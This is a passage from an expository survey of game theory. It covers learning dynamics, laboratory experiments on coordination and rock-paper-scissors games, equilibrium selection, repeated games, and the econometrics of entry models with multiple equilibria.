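There are several ways around the theorem. In two-person zero-sum games, a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's, so uncoupled rules can succeed. In a later article, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. Other uncoupled rules lead players' probabilities to a mixed equilibrium in almost all games, as Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) recount in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*. But Hart and Mas-Colell describe the known general methods as variants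 of exhaustive search, and people searching this way could take a very long time to find an equilibrium.

### Rational players who cannot predict each other

More sophisticated reasoning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, consider two people who play matching pennies every day for small treats. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat. If player A predicts that B will show tails, A will choose the best response for sure. If B predicts this, B's best response will make A's prediction wrong. For both to predict well, at least one must be randomising, and the other must know it.

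But a rational player randomises only if heads and tails are exactly equally good. Suppose the record of the first ten days leads B to expect A to play heads with probability 0.127. B would then randomise only if B's tastes made the two actions equally good at exactly that probability. Only finitely many records are possible after ten days, so B can have only finitely many predictions. Because tastes vary continuously, the probability of an exact tie at any of those predictions is zero.

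This argument covers players who care only about the current day. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead in a two-person zero-sum game where every equilibrium uses every action. Small random amounts, drawn once from a continuous distribution before play begins, alter the payoffs. Each player knows the distribution but only their own payoffs, and learns only from observed actions. Both players are perfectly rational and weight later rounds less than earlier ones. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never settles near equilibrium.

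Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier proved a seemingly contrary result, that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies their opponents actually use. As Foster and Young recount, John Nachbar showed how difficult this condition is to meet. For example, if each player believes that the other is tossing a coin with some unknown bias, both will choose a definite action on almost every day. Neither is then tossing a coin, so both beliefs are false.

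In Harsanyi's purification theorem, players also have private tastes and choose definite actions, but the frequencies of their actions approach equilibrium. Each player knows only the distribution of the other's tastes. In Foster and Young's game, the same two people meet every day with the same tastes, so their earlier choices can reveal something about their next ones. Foster and Young stress that only the players have trouble predicting each other's choices, and that an outside observer may still find average frequencies close to equilibrium. Their result also depends on perfect rationality, since their players choose the better action even when the difference is a tiny fraction of a cent.

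### Correlated equilibria and pure equilibria

Learning more reliably reaches an easier goal, such as the correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a cell of the payoff table at random and privately tells each player which action to take, and no player can gain by disobeying. In battle of the sexes, the mediator could toss a coin and send both people to Bach or both to Stravinsky. Each person's expected payoff would be 1.5, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium.

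Players can learn to act as if they had a mediator. Under a rule that Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000, each player calculates how much higher their payoff would have been if they had played each alternative in every past round where they took their most recent action. They switch to an alternative with a probability proportional to this regret, and otherwise repeat their action. If everyone follows the rule, the frequencies of the cells approach the set of correlated equilibria in every finite game. The rule is uncoupled, but this doesn't contradict the 2003 theorem, which is about convergence to Nash equilibrium.

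How useful this is to a forecaster depends on the game. Matching pennies has only one correlated equilibrium, in which each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4. In battle of the sexes, any split of probability between both players attending one concert and both attending the other is a correlated equilibrium, so the prediction is even less precise than the three Nash equilibria. Only the frequencies of past play converge, so the players may still be cycling.

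Another easier goal is to reach a pure equilibrium in most, but not all, games that have one. Johnston and colleagues study a rule in which, each round, each player repeats their last action with some fixed probability and otherwise plays the best response to the others' last actions. They prove that this leads to a pure equilibrium in almost every random game that has one, if payoffs have no ties and there are many more players than actions per player. The fraction of exceptions shrinks exponentially with the number of players. In almost all of these games, each pure equilibrium can be reached through a chain of best responses from any combination of actions that isn't itself a pure equilibrium. Because players sometimes repeat their last action at random, they eventually follow such a chain to the end.

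*Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which players best-respond one at a time. With more than two players, play reaches a pure equilibrium in almost all large games that have one if the next player to move is chosen at random, but in almost none if the players move in a fixed order. In one of the paper's examples, a game with three players and two actions each has a single pure equilibrium. A fixed order can trap play in a cycle of four cells forever, whereas play eventually escapes the cycle if the order is random.

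With two players, the order makes no difference, and the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium is about √(π/m) when each player has a large number of actions, m. For 100 actions, this chance is about 18 percent, although about 63 percent of such games have a pure equilibrium. In games without one, play of this kind can never settle.

### Computing an equilibrium

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in the 2000s that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, which includes finding the fixed points that Nash used in his proof. Computer scientists widely believe that no method can solve every problem in this class quickly. If they are right, no learning process that a computer can simulate efficiently will reach an equilibrium quickly in every large game, because simulating the process would find one quickly.

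This is a worst-case result about large games. People can solve a 2×2 game by hand, computers can quickly solve even very large two-person zero-sum games, and Bárány and colleagues' simple search usually succeeds quickly in random games. The result therefore gives no reason to doubt that people could find the equilibrium of matching pennies. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem is separate, because it depends on players not knowing one another's payoffs and would hold even if they had unlimited computing power.

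### Cycles in laboratory populations

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, looked for cycles in the play of 360 students at Zhejiang University, who played for money in 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds, with its members randomly paired in each round. A loss paid nothing, a tie paid 1, and a win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. The researchers excluded one group whose members rarely changed their action.

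On average, players chose rock 36 percent of the time, paper 33 percent and scissors 32 percent. Equilibrium is a good approximation to these totals, although with over 100,000 choices the excess of rock is too large to be chance. But the totals don't show that the groups were cycling. They tended to shift from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again. Forty-eight of the 59 groups moved in this direction on balance, and at the average speeds a full circuit took between 32 and 56 rounds. The cycles continued even when a win paid 100, although the simple dynamics above predict that they will die out when a win pays more than 2. They were also slightly faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

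Wang and colleagues trace the cycles to how people reacted to the last round. Winners mostly repeated their action. When a win paid at least 2, losers tended to switch to the action that would have beaten their opponent's last choice. A model built from these tendencies closely reproduces the speed of the cycles. Because the tendencies come from the same games as the cycles, the match shows that they are enough to produce cycling, but not that the model would predict new data.

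Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, compared games that have the same equilibrium but differ in stability. In both of their main games, the equilibrium is to play rock and paper a quarter of the time each and scissors half the time. A win in the stable game earns 60 or 30 points more than a tie, and a loss earns 12 or 6 points fewer. In the unstable game, a win earns 12 or 6 points more than a tie, and a loss earns 60 or 30 fewer. Groups of eight played for three minutes at a time, and each person earned points against the group's average mix. A coloured map on the screen showed which choices would currently earn the most points.

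When people could adjust continuously, their choices cycled in both games. Cycles in the unstable game were larger, as learning theory predicts, and in a mirror image of that game they ran in the opposite direction. Cycles in the stable game shrank but, contrary to the theory, didn't disappear. In one typical three-minute period of the stable game, the group circled the equilibrium about a dozen times. Yet average play in the stable game with gradual adjustment was 24 percent rock, 26 percent paper and 50 percent scissors, very close to equilibrium.

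Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the stable game when people chose only once every nine seconds. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) attributes this result to two mathematical mistakes in how they counted cycles, and finds significant cycles in all of these treatments after correcting the mistakes. Wang and colleagues, whose players also chose in separate rounds, found cycles too.

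The experiment also tested the TASP against equilibrium as a prediction of average play:

| | Stable game: paper | Stable game: scissors | Unstable game: paper | Unstable game: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| TASP | – | – | 31.0% | 44.9% |
| Observed: gradual adjustment | 26.5% | 50.0% | 28.1% | 49.1% |
| Observed: instant adjustment | 26.9% | 50.4% | 31.8% | 43.5% |
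| Observed: a mixture every nine seconds | 29.4% | 46.4% | 34.2% | 43.3% |
| Observed: one action every nine seconds | 32.0% | 43.3% | 33.7% | 45.8% |

Cason and colleagues rejected equilibrium in all five unstable treatments, counting the mirror-image game, and rejected the TASP in only two. Results from the stable game weaken this evidence for the TASP. Learning theory predicts equilibrium in the stable game, but when people chose a single action every nine seconds, their averages there were also close to the TASP of the unstable game, so something other than the Shapley cycle must have moved them toward it.

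The mirror-image game is better evidence for the TASP. Reversing the cycle swaps the TASP's predictions for rock and paper, to 31 percent rock and 24 percent paper. People chose rock 30 percent of the time and paper 24 percent, whereas equilibrium predicts that they choose the two equally often.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009), used a game in which the predictions are much further apart. It added a fourth action, called Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. Dumb pays a middling amount against the other three actions and nothing against itself, so it is never the best response to any single action. In equilibrium, players choose Dumb half the time, but in the unstable version of the game the TASP predicts that they will never choose it. The experiment also varied how much money the points were worth, because higher stakes should make people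 respond more sharply to payoffs. In theory, sharper responses move learners further from equilibrium in the unstable game and closer to it in the stable one.

Over about 80 rounds, the 144 participants chose Dumb 26 percent of the time in the unstable game with high stakes and 37 percent with low stakes. In the stable game, they chose it 38 percent of the time with high stakes and 42 percent with low stakes. As learning theory predicts, they chose Dumb least often in the unstable game with high stakes. Quantal response equilibrium wrongly predicts that higher stakes would bring play closer to Nash equilibrium.

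But 26 percent is also about what we would expect if people chose among four actions at random, and far from the TASP's prediction of zero. Dumb became more common over time even in the unstable game. When Cason and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices, the estimated sensitivity to payoffs was too low for the model to predict a cycle.

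## Which equilibrium to predict when there are several

In battle of the sexes, players who keep adjusting to each other always end up at a concert together, but which concert depends on how they started. A forecaster who doesn't know the starting point needs some other reason to expect one equilibrium over the other, and Nash's own argument for treating equilibrium as a prediction does not provide such a reason.

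### Nash's argument from a unique prediction

Nash's 1950 thesis contains a second justification of equilibrium besides mass action. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, quotes the passage, which amounts to three premises:

1. There is exactly one rational prediction of what each player will do.
2. The players can work out this prediction, so they know what to expect of one another.
3. Knowing it gives no player a reason to act differently.

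It follows that the predicted strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The argument shows that a unique prediction would have to be an equilibrium, but not that there is a unique prediction. In battle of the sexes, "both go to Bach" and "both go to Stravinsky" each satisfy the second and third premises. If the theory predicts only the set of these two equilibria, a row player who knows the theory still doesn't know where the column player will go, so she can't work out her best response. As van Damme points out, the argument seems to require a theory that selects one equilibrium in every game.

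### What rationality alone allows

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently asked what follows from common knowledge of rationality and the payoffs alone, without the first premise. A rational player takes only actions that are best responses to some belief about what the others will do, so everyone can rule out the rest. Some of the remaining actions may have been best responses only to actions that are now ruled out, so everyone can rule those out too, and so on. Game theorists call the actions left at the end rationalizable.

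Sometimes only one action survives when players repeatedly rule out actions that can't be best responses. In a game where two players each choose a number up to 100 and the larger number wins a prize, the lowest number is never a best response, because at best it ties. Once both players rule it out, they can rule out the next lowest for the same reason, and so on until only 100 is left.

In battle of the sexes, all four cells are consistent with common knowledge of rationality. The row player may choose Bach because she expects the column player to choose it, believing that he expects her to choose it too. The column player may choose Stravinsky by the same reasoning. Neither has made a mistake in logic, but they fail to coordinate. Something other than common knowledge of rationality must therefore keep players out of the two cells where their choices differ. Aumann and Brandenburger derived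 equilibrium from weaker assumptions about rationality, but only by assuming that each player also knows what the other expects.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The most ambitious attempt to supply the missing principle is a 1988 book by Harsanyi and Selten, which describes a procedure for choosing one equilibrium in every finite game. Its two main criteria conflict in the stag hunt, a game that goes back to a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both hunt it, while either can catch a hare alone. Van Damme uses these payoffs:

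| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two pure equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff, so it is payoff-dominant. But if a hunter thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p from stag and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from hare. Stag is better only if p is above 2/3. A hunter who considers the partner equally likely to do either expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare. Hare is therefore risk-dominant, meaning roughly that it is the best response to a wider range of beliefs. For any 2×2 game with two such equilibria, Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses from deviating alone at each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Here the product is 1 × 1 for stag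 and 2 × 2 for hare.

Payoff dominance assumes that players trust each other to aim for the outcome they all prefer. Talking beforehand may not create that trust. Aumann observed that in a game like this one, a hunter who intends to hunt hare still gains if his partner hunts stag, getting 3 instead of 2. He therefore has a reason to promise stag whatever he intends to do.

Risk dominance assumes instead that players start out in doubt and that only their best responses matter. Suppose each hunter receives a bonus of 10 whenever the partner hunts stag. Each now gets 14 if both hunt stag and still gets 2 if both hunt hare. Oddly, hare is still risk-dominant, because nobody's best response has changed. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the two criteria conflict, though van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure also assumes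 that players make each possible mistake with the same small probability, so the equilibrium it selects can change if the modeller lists the same action twice.

Neither criterion selects an equilibrium in battle of the sexes. The players disagree about which pure equilibrium is better, and the products of their losses from deviating are equal, 2 × 1 and 1 × 2. Any rule that uses only the payoffs and treats the players alike either makes no prediction or selects the mixed equilibrium.

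### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, tested both criteria. In the main part of their experiment, 70 students each played 16 different stag hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. In every game, two players who both hunted stag got 90 points each, and two who both hunted hare got 60 each. The games differed in what a lone stag hunter got (10 to 40) and in what the partner who hunted hare got (25 to 85). Stag was risk-dominant in half the games.

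By the last round, most players chose stag in only seven of the 16 games, although stag was payoff-dominant in all of them. Risk dominance was a better predictor, since most players chose the risk-dominant action in 14 games, split evenly in one, and chose the other action in one. Averaged over the eight games where stag was risk-dominant, the share of players choosing stag rose from 74 percent in the first round to 80 percent in the last. In the other eight games, it fell from 48 to 22 percent.

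Dal Bó and colleagues nevertheless conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to hunt stag. In one game where stag was risk-dominant, one session ended with more than 90 percent choosing stag and another with fewer than 20 percent. They also collected data from eight earlier experiments with 970 people. In games where hare was risk-dominant, the share choosing stag in the eighth round ranged from 0 to 100 percent across sessions. How much doubt about the partner a player can have before stag stops being the best response is a better guide than either criterion. More people choose stag when this limit is higher. In van Damme's game, the limit is a one-third chance that the partner chooses hare.

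Even this measure does not fully predict what people choose. In one game where hare was risk-dominant, only 20 percent of players chose stag by the last round when they played it along with the 15 other games. When a different group played only that game, stag was more common from the start and rose to high levels with experience. The payoffs were identical, so no rule based only on the payoffs can predict both results. The extra mental effort of playing many games might explain the difference, but people behaved much as before when Dal Bó and colleagues complicated the single game by adding three actions.

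### Larger groups and the effect of a bad start

Doubt matters more when success depends on many people. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 people choose an effort from 1 to 7. Each person's payoff in dollars was

0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort) + 0.6.

It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same effort, whatever the level. Everyone earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1, but a person who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Raising one's effort by one unit costs 10 cents and brings in 20 cents if everyone else chooses at least the new level, so it pays on average only if that is more likely than not. A single partner therefore has to choose at least that level with a probability of more than 50 percent, while 14 others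 who choose independently each have to do so with a probability of more than 95 percent.

Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, compares the results with the selection rules. In the first round, 31 percent of people in the large groups chose 7, the payoff-dominant effort, and only 2 percent chose 1, the risk-dominant one. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2009), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking in Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Coordination Games*, also found that payoff dominance fits initial play better than risk dominance. But over the following rounds the large groups moved toward 1, the worst equilibrium for everyone, so risk dominance better predicted where they were heading. When people instead played in pairs with a new partner each round, their efforts showed little or no trend.

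In a later experiment by the same team, groups of nine played a similar game in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort, so one cautious person could no longer spoil the result. Every group settled at the equilibrium that matched its first-round median, which varied from group to group and was usually below the best level. The first-round median was therefore the best predictor of the outcome, and nobody could have deduced it from the payoffs.

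Van Huyck and his colleagues then changed the outcome without changing the game, by auctioning its nine places among 18 people before each round. In all eight groups, the price rose to a level that the winners could recover only in the best equilibrium, and each group reached that equilibrium within five rounds. All six groups that played without the auction had settled on worse equilibria. This may be partly because the most optimistic people bid highest in the auction, but Crawford thinks the improvement was too large for that to be the only reason. People also seem to have inferred from the price that the other winners intended to choose high effort.

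### Rare mistakes in the long run

The large groups' drift toward the risk-dominant equilibrium resembles a result that Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, published in 1993. They studied populations in which people usually choose a best response to what others have been doing but occasionally make a mistake or experiment. Sometimes enough mistakes accumulate to move the population from one equilibrium to another. If mistakes are rare enough, a population in a game like the stag hunt spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

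Suppose 30 people repeatedly play van Damme's stag hunt against one another. If all are hunting stag, 11 must switch to hare by mistake at the same time before hare becomes the best response. If all are hunting hare, 21 must switch by mistake at the same time before stag does. When mistakes are rare, 21 at once are far less likely than 11, which favors hare as the prediction. This result depends on the assumption that mistakes are independent and about equally likely in both directions. If people were much more willing to experiment with stag than with hare, it could reverse.

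The long-run equilibrium can also take a very long time to arrive. If each person errs in 1 percent of rounds, 11 or more of the 30 will err in the same round about once in 200 trillion rounds. A group that begins by hunting stag would in practice keep doing so, and a forecaster should rely on its history instead of the theory. Glenn Ellison showed that the wait is much shorter if people respond only to a few neighbours, because a small cluster of mistakes can then spread.

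The prediction also depends on how people are assumed to learn. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* compares people who respond to their beliefs about others with people who copy whoever is doing well. It shows that, in the games it studies, copying always leads to an efficient equilibrium as the stakes grow without limit, while belief-based learning never does.

### Slight differences in what players know

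Hans Carlsson and van Damme also reached risk dominance in 1993 through a different approach, which they called global games. They assumed that each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. Van Damme illustrates this with a stag hunt in which hare pays x if the partner also hunts hare and x + 1 if the partner hunts stag. Stag still pays 4 if both hunt it and 0 otherwise, so x = 2 gives the table above. Stag is better whatever the partner does when x is below 0, and hare is better whatever the partner does when x is above 3. If x is between 0 and 3 and the players know it exactly, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria.

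Now suppose each hunter gets only a slightly inaccurate reading of x. Anyone whose reading is clearly above 3 hunts hare. A hunter whose reading is just below 3 thinks the partner's reading is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is at least an even chance that the partner will hunt hare. Stag is then worth at most 2 and hare about 3.5, so this hunter also chooses hare. The same reasoning applies to successively lower readings, down to 1.5, where stag and hare are both worth 2. Starting from readings below 0, similar reasoning shows that hunters choose stag for all readings up to 1.5. This leaves one equilibrium, which matches risk dominance and has both hunters choosing hare at x = 2.

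Harsanyi's purification theorem also adds small private differences to the payoffs, but it leaves both pure equilibria of battle of the sexes in place. Harsanyi's players have unrelated tastes, whereas Carlsson and van Damme's have inaccurate readings of the same number. One hunter's reading is therefore evidence about the other's, so the hunters can reason step by step from cases where the right action is obvious to cases where it isn't.

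The conclusion depends on that chain, and each step can move the boundary by at most twice the largest error. If readings are accurate to within 0.01, moving the boundary from 3 to 1.5 takes at least 75 steps. In experiments, people seldom reason more than about three steps about one another's beliefs, according to Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*. Public news can also undo the result, because a single equilibrium remains only if players' private information is precise enough relative to the public information.

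Heinemann and colleagues tested the theory with a game modelled on a currency attack. In each session, 15 students chose between a safe payoff and a risky one. The risky option paid Y, a number between 10 and 90, but only if enough people chose it. The higher Y was, the fewer people were needed. Everyone knew Y in 13 sessions, while in 12 others each person saw a private signal within 10 points of it. With private signals, the theory predicts a single cutoff above which people take the risk, but when everyone knows Y, a wide range of cutoffs is possible in equilibrium.

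| Safe payoff | People needed when Y is 60 | Payoff-dominant cutoff | Predicted cutoff, private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, Y known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 20 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 3 | 50 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

Cutoffs rose with the safe payoff and with the number of people needed, as global games predict. But when the safe payoff was 50, people with private signals used much lower cutoffs than the only equilibrium of their game predicts. In the last row, the ten sessions averaged 54.7 with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the predicted 66 is far outside their range. Many participants reported a simpler rule, taking the risky option whenever its payoff exceeded the safe one by some fixed margin, often 10 or 20 points, and adjusting the margin with experience.

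The comparison between public and private information is the most direct evidence on whether multiple equilibria make behaviour unpredictable. In the second row, cutoffs ranged from about 38 to 50 in the ten sessions with private signals, where the game has one equilibrium, and from about 33 to 48 in the nine sessions where everyone knew Y and the game has many. Cutoffs hardly varied more with many equilibria than with one. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), also concludes that predictability was about the same in both conditions. So a game with several equilibria can produce quite regular behaviour, even though equilibrium theory does not explain the regularity.

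### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often coordinate using details that a payoff table omits. Two people who must name the same side of a coin to win a prize have two equally good equilibria, but both may see heads as the obvious choice because people usually say it first. Schelling called an equilibrium that stands out in this way a focal point. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes a focal point as the result of a "meeting of minds" based on cues that everybody knows.

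Schelling tested this informally with a version of battle of the sexes. If both people chose heads, A would get $3 and B $2. If both chose tails, A would get $2 and B $3. Sixteen of 22 people in role A chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 in role B, even though B would earn more if both chose tails. A randomly matched pair would have coordinated about 58 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent in the mixed equilibrium.

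Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, ran a more careful version of the test that separated what people like from what they expect others to choose. They asked some people to name a flower, for example, and others to try to name the same flower as an unseen partner. Answers were much more concentrated among those trying to match, and many later experiments have replicated this.

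Focal points are less reliable when the players' interests differ. In 2008 Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich found that a difference of as little as two percent between the players' payoffs could bring coordination below the rate that random choice would give. They proposed that people think first about the payoffs and use labels only to break ties. In later experiments, results from some games fit this explanation and others fit Schelling's. Schelling's own result suggests that focal points still work when interests differ, but it came from a small questionnaire.

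Using focal points to predict an equilibrium requires the extra assumption that players share a view of what stands out, and a forecaster has to discover that view by asking people or watching them. Schelling compared trying to find focal points by theory alone to trying to prove by formal deduction that a joke is funny.

### Repeated games and the folk theorem

A game has many more equilibria when the same people play it repeatedly. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l, where g and l are positive. If they play only once, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

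Suppose instead that after each round the game continues with probability δ. A player using the strategy called Grim cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Against Grim, a player who always cooperates expects a total of 1/(1 − δ), while one who defects at once gets 1 + g and nothing afterwards. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to use Grim, and so always cooperate, if δ is at least g/(1 + g). But defecting forever is still an equilibrium, and if δ is high enough, so are many patterns in between, such as taking turns. The folk theorem states that if players care enough about the future, any feasible average payoffs can arise in equilibrium as long as each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves. The set-valued prediction therefore excludes very little when players are patient.

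Economists who study secret agreements between firms often assume that the firms will reach an equilibrium that is best for them. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) examined what people do, using 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in experiments from 15 papers. Each person played several repeated games with different partners. In the first round of the seventh game, 14 percent cooperated where cooperation could not be an equilibrium and 49 percent where it could, so equilibrium helps predict where cooperation will be rare. Their earlier experiment, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also found that cooperation falls to low levels with experience when no equilibrium supports it.

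Where cooperation can be an equilibrium, though, half the people defected, and the cooperation rate varied widely with the payoffs. When g and l were both 1/3 and δ was 0.875, 86 percent cooperated. When g was 1, l was 8 and δ was 0.75, almost nobody did, although cooperation was also an equilibrium. The condition δ ≥ g/(1 + g) does not depend on l, the loss from cooperating with someone who defects, but people evidently worry about that loss.

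Risk dominance takes this loss into account. If the players consider only Grim and permanent defection, and think the other is equally likely to use either, Grim is the better choice when

δ ≥ (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

With g = 1 and l = 8, δ would have to be at least 0.9. In the seventh game, 56 percent of people cooperated in the first round where this condition held, compared with 16 percent where it did not. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in games played only once. As in the stag hunts, passing the threshold doesn't guarantee that most people will cooperate, and cooperation becomes common only when it is the best choice even for someone with considerable doubt about the other player.

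Chance experiences also influence which equilibrium groups move toward. People were 12 percentage points more likely to begin a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, and about six points more likely if their previous game had happened to last 15 rounds instead of five.

The folk theorem allows endless patterns of behaviour, but people use few of them. Dal Bó and Fréchette compare estimates of people's strategies from 17 combinations of payoffs and δ. In 15 of these, most people used permanent defection, Grim or tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action. The share using each one varies greatly with the payoffs. Permanent defection accounted for 91 percent of strategies in one case and none in another. Researchers had to estimate these shares from the choices people made.

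## Estimating a game from field data without knowing which equilibrium was played

In a laboratory stag hunt, the experimenter sets the payoffs and sees which equilibrium people reach. An economist studying airlines or shops usually sees only what firms did in many separate markets. The economist then tries to infer the firms' payoffs from their actions, for example how much a rival's entry reduces a firm's profit.

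The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the payoffs that make the observed data most probable. It needs a single probability for each outcome, and a game with several equilibria doesn't supply one. *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria* (Jovanovic, 1989) provides a framework for working out what such a model still implies about data. *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) separates incoherent models, which have no solution in some circumstances, from incomplete ones, which sometimes have more than one. A game with several equilibria is an incomplete model unless the economist adds a rule for selecting among them.

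### Two firms and one market

Suppose two firms each decide whether to enter a market. Each firm independently draws a number u, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which measures how well the market suits it. A firm earns u − 0.3 if it enters alone, u − 0.7 if its rival enters too, and nothing if it stays out. Both firms know both numbers, but the economist sees only which firms entered.

A firm with u below 0.3 always stays out, and one with u above 0.7 always enters. A firm with u between 0.3 and 0.7 enters only if its rival stays out. Both firms are in this middle range with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the market then has two pure equilibria, "only firm 1 enters" and "only firm 2 enters". We call such a market contested.

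| Outcome | Probability that it is the only pure equilibrium | Probability that it is a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Neither enters | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both enter | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Only firm 1 enters | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Only firm 2 enters | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Total | 0.84 | 1.16 |

The probability that only firm 1 enters is between 0.33 and 0.49, depending on how often it gets the contested markets. The right-hand column can't serve as a likelihood because it counts the contested markets twice and adds up to 1.16. *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) describes this problem and the main ways to handle it.

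### Predicting only the number of entrants

Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss avoided the problem in the early 1990s by predicting only the number of entrants, which is the same in all the pure equilibria. Exactly one firm enters a contested market, so the model gives definite probabilities of 0.09, 0.82 and 0.09 for zero, one and two entrants, and it can be estimated by maximum likelihood again. If a firm needs u above a to enter alone and above b to enter against a rival, the probability of no entrants is a² and that of two is (1 − b)². An economist who finds no firm in 9 percent of markets and two firms in another 9 percent can infer that a is 0.3 and b is 0.7.

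The drawback is that the economist ignores which firm entered. If a and b differ between the firms, there are four unknowns, but the numbers of entrants give only two independent frequencies.

The number of entrants may also differ between equilibria. If each firm gains from the other's presence, as shops in a shopping district might, both may enter in one equilibrium and neither in the other. Ciliberto and Tamer give another example, a market with room for either one large firm or two small ones.

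Mixed equilibria can bias the estimates even in the original game. A contested market also has an equilibrium in which firm 1 enters with probability (u₂ − 0.3)/0.4 and firm 2 with probability (u₁ − 0.3)/0.4, which makes each firm indifferent about entering. In this equilibrium, each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time on average across contested markets. If firms played it in every contested market, 13 percent of all markets would have no firm and 13 percent would have two. An economist who assumed pure equilibria would estimate a at 0.36 and b at 0.64, giving a loss from a rival's entry of 0.28 instead of 0.40. Bresnahan and Reiss ruled out mixed equilibria by assumption, and most later work on entry has done the same.

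### Estimating a selection rule

Another option is to complete the model by assuming that firm 1 gets a share λ of the contested markets. The probability that only firm 1 enters is then 0.33 + 0.16λ, and every outcome again has a single probability. According to Ciliberto and Tamer, Paul Bjorn and Quang Vuong assumed that the selection probabilities were constant, while Patrick Bajari, Han Hong and Stephen Ryan let them vary more flexibly and estimated them together with the payoffs.

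λ is easy to estimate when the payoffs are known, but when they must be estimated too, assuming the wrong selection rule can bias the payoff estimates without worsening the fit. Suppose firm 1 gets every contested market, perhaps because it moves faster. Neither firm enters in 9 percent of markets, both enter in 9 percent, only firm 1 enters in 49 percent, and only firm 2 enters in 33 percent. The economist knows that a is 0.3 for both firms but doesn't know how much each loses when its rival enters. If she assumes that the two firms are equally likely to get a contested market, she will estimate losses of 0.26 for firm 1 and 0.49 for firm 2, when both are really 0.40. These wrong estimates reproduce all four frequencies exactly, so more data of this kind would not expose the error.

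Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, note that several plausible selection rules led to notably different conclusions about how airlines compete in Steven Berry's 1992 study. They add that a new policy may change which firm enters a contested market, so a rule that described the past well may fail in a forecast.

Equilibrium selection can matter a good deal in practice. Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, estimated a model of smoking among teenagers who influence one another at school and within groups of friends. At the estimated payoffs, multiple equilibria were widespread, and selection among them accounted for about 15 percent of the smoking they observed.

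### Bounds on the payoffs

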